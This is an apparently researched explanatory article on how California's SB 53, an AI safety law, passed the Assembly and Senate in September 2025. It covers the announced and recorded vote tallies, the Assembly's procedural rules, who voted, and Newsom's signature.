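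The video is the better source for the exact words and time of the debate. Proposition 54, the 2016 ballot measure that created the 72-hour rule, also requires the Legislature to post recordings of its public proceedings online within 24 hours and keep them available for at least 20 years. The Assembly archives its recordings on its website. The California Channel, a cable network that used to broadcast floor sessions, closed in October 2019 and so did not carry this debate.

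## How the vote was counted and how the bill became law

After Bauer-Kahan finished, Josh Lowenthal opened the roll and members voted electronically. He called for votes three times and told the clerk to close the roll, then said "Excuse me" and called once more. CalMatters' transcript does not show why he waited. He announced 45 ayes and 7 noes and declared the measure passed. The California Assembly's Journal lists 59 ayes and 7 noes. Both counts are correct because members can add votes after the announcement.

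### Why there are two tallies

Rule 104 of the California State Assembly's standing rules lets a member who was absent for a vote add their vote later if the house has not yet adjourned for that legislative day, no one objects, and the addition does not change the outcome. Rule 106 lets members change a vote they have already cast under the same conditions, but they must also announce the change to the house.

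The Journal lists changed votes below the roll call. For AB 531, the bill after SB 53, it lists Stan Ellis's switch from no to aye. It lists no changes for SB 53, so the difference between the two tallies comes entirely from 14 added ayes. It does not show which members added them.

They probably had plenty of time, because a legislative day lasts until the house adjourns. The Assembly recessed at 2:51 a.m. on Saturday without adjourning, and resumed at 10:14 that morning in the same legislative day.

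State law looks stricter than the Assembly's rule on adding or changing a vote after the announcement. *Government Code section 9925*, as published by Public.Law, requires the consent of four-fifths of the house, which would be 64 of the Assembly's 80 members. The Assembly's rule requires only that nobody object, so the Assembly seems to treat silence as consent.

A gap of 14 votes was ordinary that day:

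| Question | Announced tally | Recorded tally |
|---|---|---|
| Carl DeMaio's motion to shelve AB 1207 | 13–45 | 19–53 |
| SB 855, sale of armories | 61–0 | 80–0 |
| Motion to take up two budget bills out of order | 45–17 | 55–20 |
| SB 63, Bay Area transit funding | 41–19 | 46–20 |
| AB 154, a budget bill on greenhouse gases | 58–0 | 71–1 |
| SB 451, gambling | 58–0 | 79–0 |
| **SB 53** | **45–7** | **59–7** |
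| AB 531, geothermal energy | 51–5 | 69–4 |

SB 53 passed on the announced tally, although the recorded tally is the official one and the better measure of how much support the bill had. If Lowenthal had announced 40 ayes, the bill would have failed, even with the 14 votes that members added later, because added votes cannot change the outcome. SB 53 passed with four votes to spare, not the 18 that the Journal's tally suggests. Wiener's other bill in the table, SB 63, had no votes to spare.

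The Senate's floor analysis of SB 53 also uses the announced figure, listing the Assembly vote as 45 to 7.

### Who voted and who did not

The Journal lists names without parties. Matching the names to parties gives this result:

| | Aye | No | No recorded vote | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 55 | 0 | 5 | 60 |
| Republicans | 4 | 7 | 9 | 20 |
| **All members** | **59** | **7** | **14** | **80** |

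The four Republicans who voted for the bill were Diane Dixon, Jeff Gonzalez, Natasha Johnson and Kate Sanchez. The seven who voted against it were DeMaio, Ellis, Heather Hadwick, Josh Hoover, Alexandra Macedo, David Tangipa and Greg Wallis.

Democrats cast enough votes to pass SB 53 on their own. The bill needed 41 ayes, and even if all four Republican supporters were among the original 45, Democrats cast the other 41.

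Republican opposition to SB 53 was still light by the standards of that day. Earlier in the session, the Assembly had voted on SB 57, which dealt with the costs that data centers could impose on other electricity customers. Its floor manager called it "a study bill", yet 18 Republicans voted against it. Gonzalez spoke against SB 57, saying his district had 20% unemployment and needed data centers. He, Dixon and Sanchez voted no on that bill and aye on SB 53, and none of them explained the difference on the floor. One plausible reason is that SB 57 affected an industry Gonzalez wanted to attract to his district, while most of SB 53's duties fell on a few very large companies.

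The largest group of Republicans did not vote: Juan Alanis, Leticia Castillo, Phillip Chen, Laurie Davies, Heath Flora, James Gallagher, Tom Lackey, Joe Patterson and Tri Ta. The five Democrats with no recorded vote were Jasmeet Bains, Jesse Gabriel, Corey Jackson, Tina McKinnor and James Ramos.

All 14 had answered the quorum call that afternoon, so none was away for the whole day. Thirteen have a recorded vote on SB 451, the bill just before SB 53, and nine have one on AB 531, the bill just after it. These records do not prove that they were in the room, since they could have added those votes later too. Jackson was certainly there shortly before the SB 53 debate, because he joked about gambling during the debate on SB 451. Gabriel had presented AB 154 not long before.

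Rule 104 requires every member in the chamber to vote unless the house excuses them. If a member refuses after the presiding officer asks them to vote, the clerk records their name in the Journal, which has no such entry for SB 53. Members may also have a written explanation of up to 50 words printed after a roll call, but nobody did so for this one. A member can also explain a recusal by letter. Patterson did so later that night for another bill, AB 1043, and the Journal printed his letter citing a possible conflict of interest.

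The 14 members who did not vote might have quietly opposed the bill, stepped out for a few minutes or not cared enough to vote. They could have added an aye afterward, as 14 of their colleagues apparently did, and the fact that they didn't suggests at least a lack of enthusiasm. But it is weak evidence of opposition, because by then another vote would not have changed the outcome.

Passage takes 41 ayes however many members vote no, so a member who wants to stop a bill can do as much by not voting as by voting no, and has less to explain to the bill's supporters. When Lowenthal announced the result on SB 53, 45 members had voted aye and 28 had not voted. If five of those 45 had not voted either, the bill would have fallen one vote short.

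### How a bill fails: SB 295

Bauer-Kahan's remedy would have been to move a *call of the Assembly*, which postpones the result while officers bring in absent members. She had done this a little earlier to pause the vote on SB 295, Senator Melissa Hurtado's bill on algorithms that set prices using competitors' private data.

Any member may ask for a call between the roll call and the announcement of the result, and a majority of those voting can order one. The sergeant at arms then locks the doors, and members need the Speaker's written permission to leave. The rules allow officers to take absent members into custody, with help from the highway patrol if necessary. The house can conduct other business during the call.

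The Assembly passed SB 53 while this call was in effect. Officers were supposed to be bringing in the missing members during the vote, but 28 of the 80 members still had not voted when Lowenthal announced the result.

A call can save a bill that is just short of the 41 votes it needs to pass. The Assembly had also placed SB 274, on automated license plate readers, under a call. At 12:27 a.m. Bauer-Kahan moved to end the call, and the bill passed 41 to 29.

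SB 295 did not get enough votes to pass the Assembly on 13 September. Since Democrats held 60 seats, at least 20 of them must have declined to vote aye. The 20 Republicans could not have defeated the bill alone. Bauer-Kahan had been given extra time to find more votes but did not find enough.

The California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) shows that Bauer-Kahan moved to reconsider the vote on SB 295 and that the Assembly agreed. Under Rule 100, this put the bill back where it had stood before the vote, so its supporters could try again in 2026.

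SB 53 could probably have followed the same path if it had fallen short. Bauer-Kahan could have asked for a call, and the 14 ayes that members added later suggest she would have found the votes. If the call had failed, she could have sought reconsideration and waited until January. The bill's opponents had no equivalent option once it passed, because in the last two legislative days before the autumn recess, Rule 100 bars any motion to reconsider the passage of a Senate bill that is going back to the Senate.

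The Assembly could pass bills after the midnight deadline by suspending two joint rules of the Assembly and Senate, as it did on the 13th for SB 274 and several other bills. SB 53 passed before midnight and did not need the suspension.

### The Senate's concurrence

The Senate took up the Assembly's amendments shortly before 1:30 a.m. on 13 September. CalMatters' *Senate Floor* (2025) shows the clerk starting to call the roll before anyone had introduced the bill. Wiener said, "I'm cool just voting," but then gave a short summary.

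He told senators that the amendments came from discussions with "the administration and stakeholders". He said they dropped the independent audits, raised the revenue threshold, excluded models below the computing threshold, and did other valuable things to protect the public and ensure AI safety. Nobody else spoke, and the Senate accepted the amendments 29 to 8.

His summary was accurate but incomplete, and it was an odd guide to what the senators were deciding. He described how the bill had shrunk since July, when the audits and the original revenue threshold were added, but the bill had left the Senate before then. The bigger change since the May version was the addition of most of the bill's duties on AI companies.

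The Senate voted 37–0 for the bill in May and 29–8 for it in September, after duties had been added. A senator could consistently support the May bill and oppose the added duties, so the eight votes against it in September do not show that eight senators changed their minds about the same proposal.

The eight no votes may also reflect party more than anything specific to AI. The Senate also voted 29–8 that day on at least five other bills, including ones on transit funding, public campaign financing and employees' rights at work. The daily summary does not list votes by name, but the repeated count looks like party-line voting in a chamber with 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans.

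Later that night, Wiener submitted a letter to the Senate's Journal to clarify what he intended SB 53 to require of frontier developers. He said both parties had cleared it. Such a letter does not change the text of a law, but a court might consult it if a provision were unclear. Because both houses had already voted, the letter is better evidence of what Wiener meant than of what the members who passed the bill understood.

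### Newsom's signature

Clerks then prepared the final copy, and the Legislature presented the bill to Newsom on 23 September. He signed it on 29 September, and it became Chapter 138 of the Statutes of 2025.

Newsom said California had shown it could protect its communities while letting the AI industry thrive, and that SB 53 struck the right balance. In his signing message, he presented the law partly as a way to press Washington for national standards. If the federal government adopted standards at least as protective, he wrote, California would need to align its rules with them so that companies did not face duplicate or conflicting requirements.

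SB 53 did not answer every objection Newsom had raised to SB 1047. It still selects models by the computing power used to train them, and its main duties do not depend on whether anyone uses them in a high-risk setting. The larger change was that SB 53 requires companies to publish and follow their own plans, and leaves out SB 1047's rules on shutdown and release. If the law covered the wrong models, it would therefore burden developers less than SB 1047 would have.

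### The law in force

The act took effect on 1 January 2026. In December 2025, President Donald Trump had signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which could include SB 53. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the federal government would need a court ruling against SB 53 or a valid federal law that overrides it.

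Under SB 53, OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer can then follow the federal standard instead. This provision is much narrower than OpenAI's August 2025 proposal because it covers only incident reporting.

The first official reviews are due on 1 January 2027. The Department of Technology's will cover the act's definitions, and OES's will cover critical safety incidents. Individual incident reports are confidential, so the OES summary may be the public's best indication of how often companies have used the reporting system, though it will not include incidents they failed to report.
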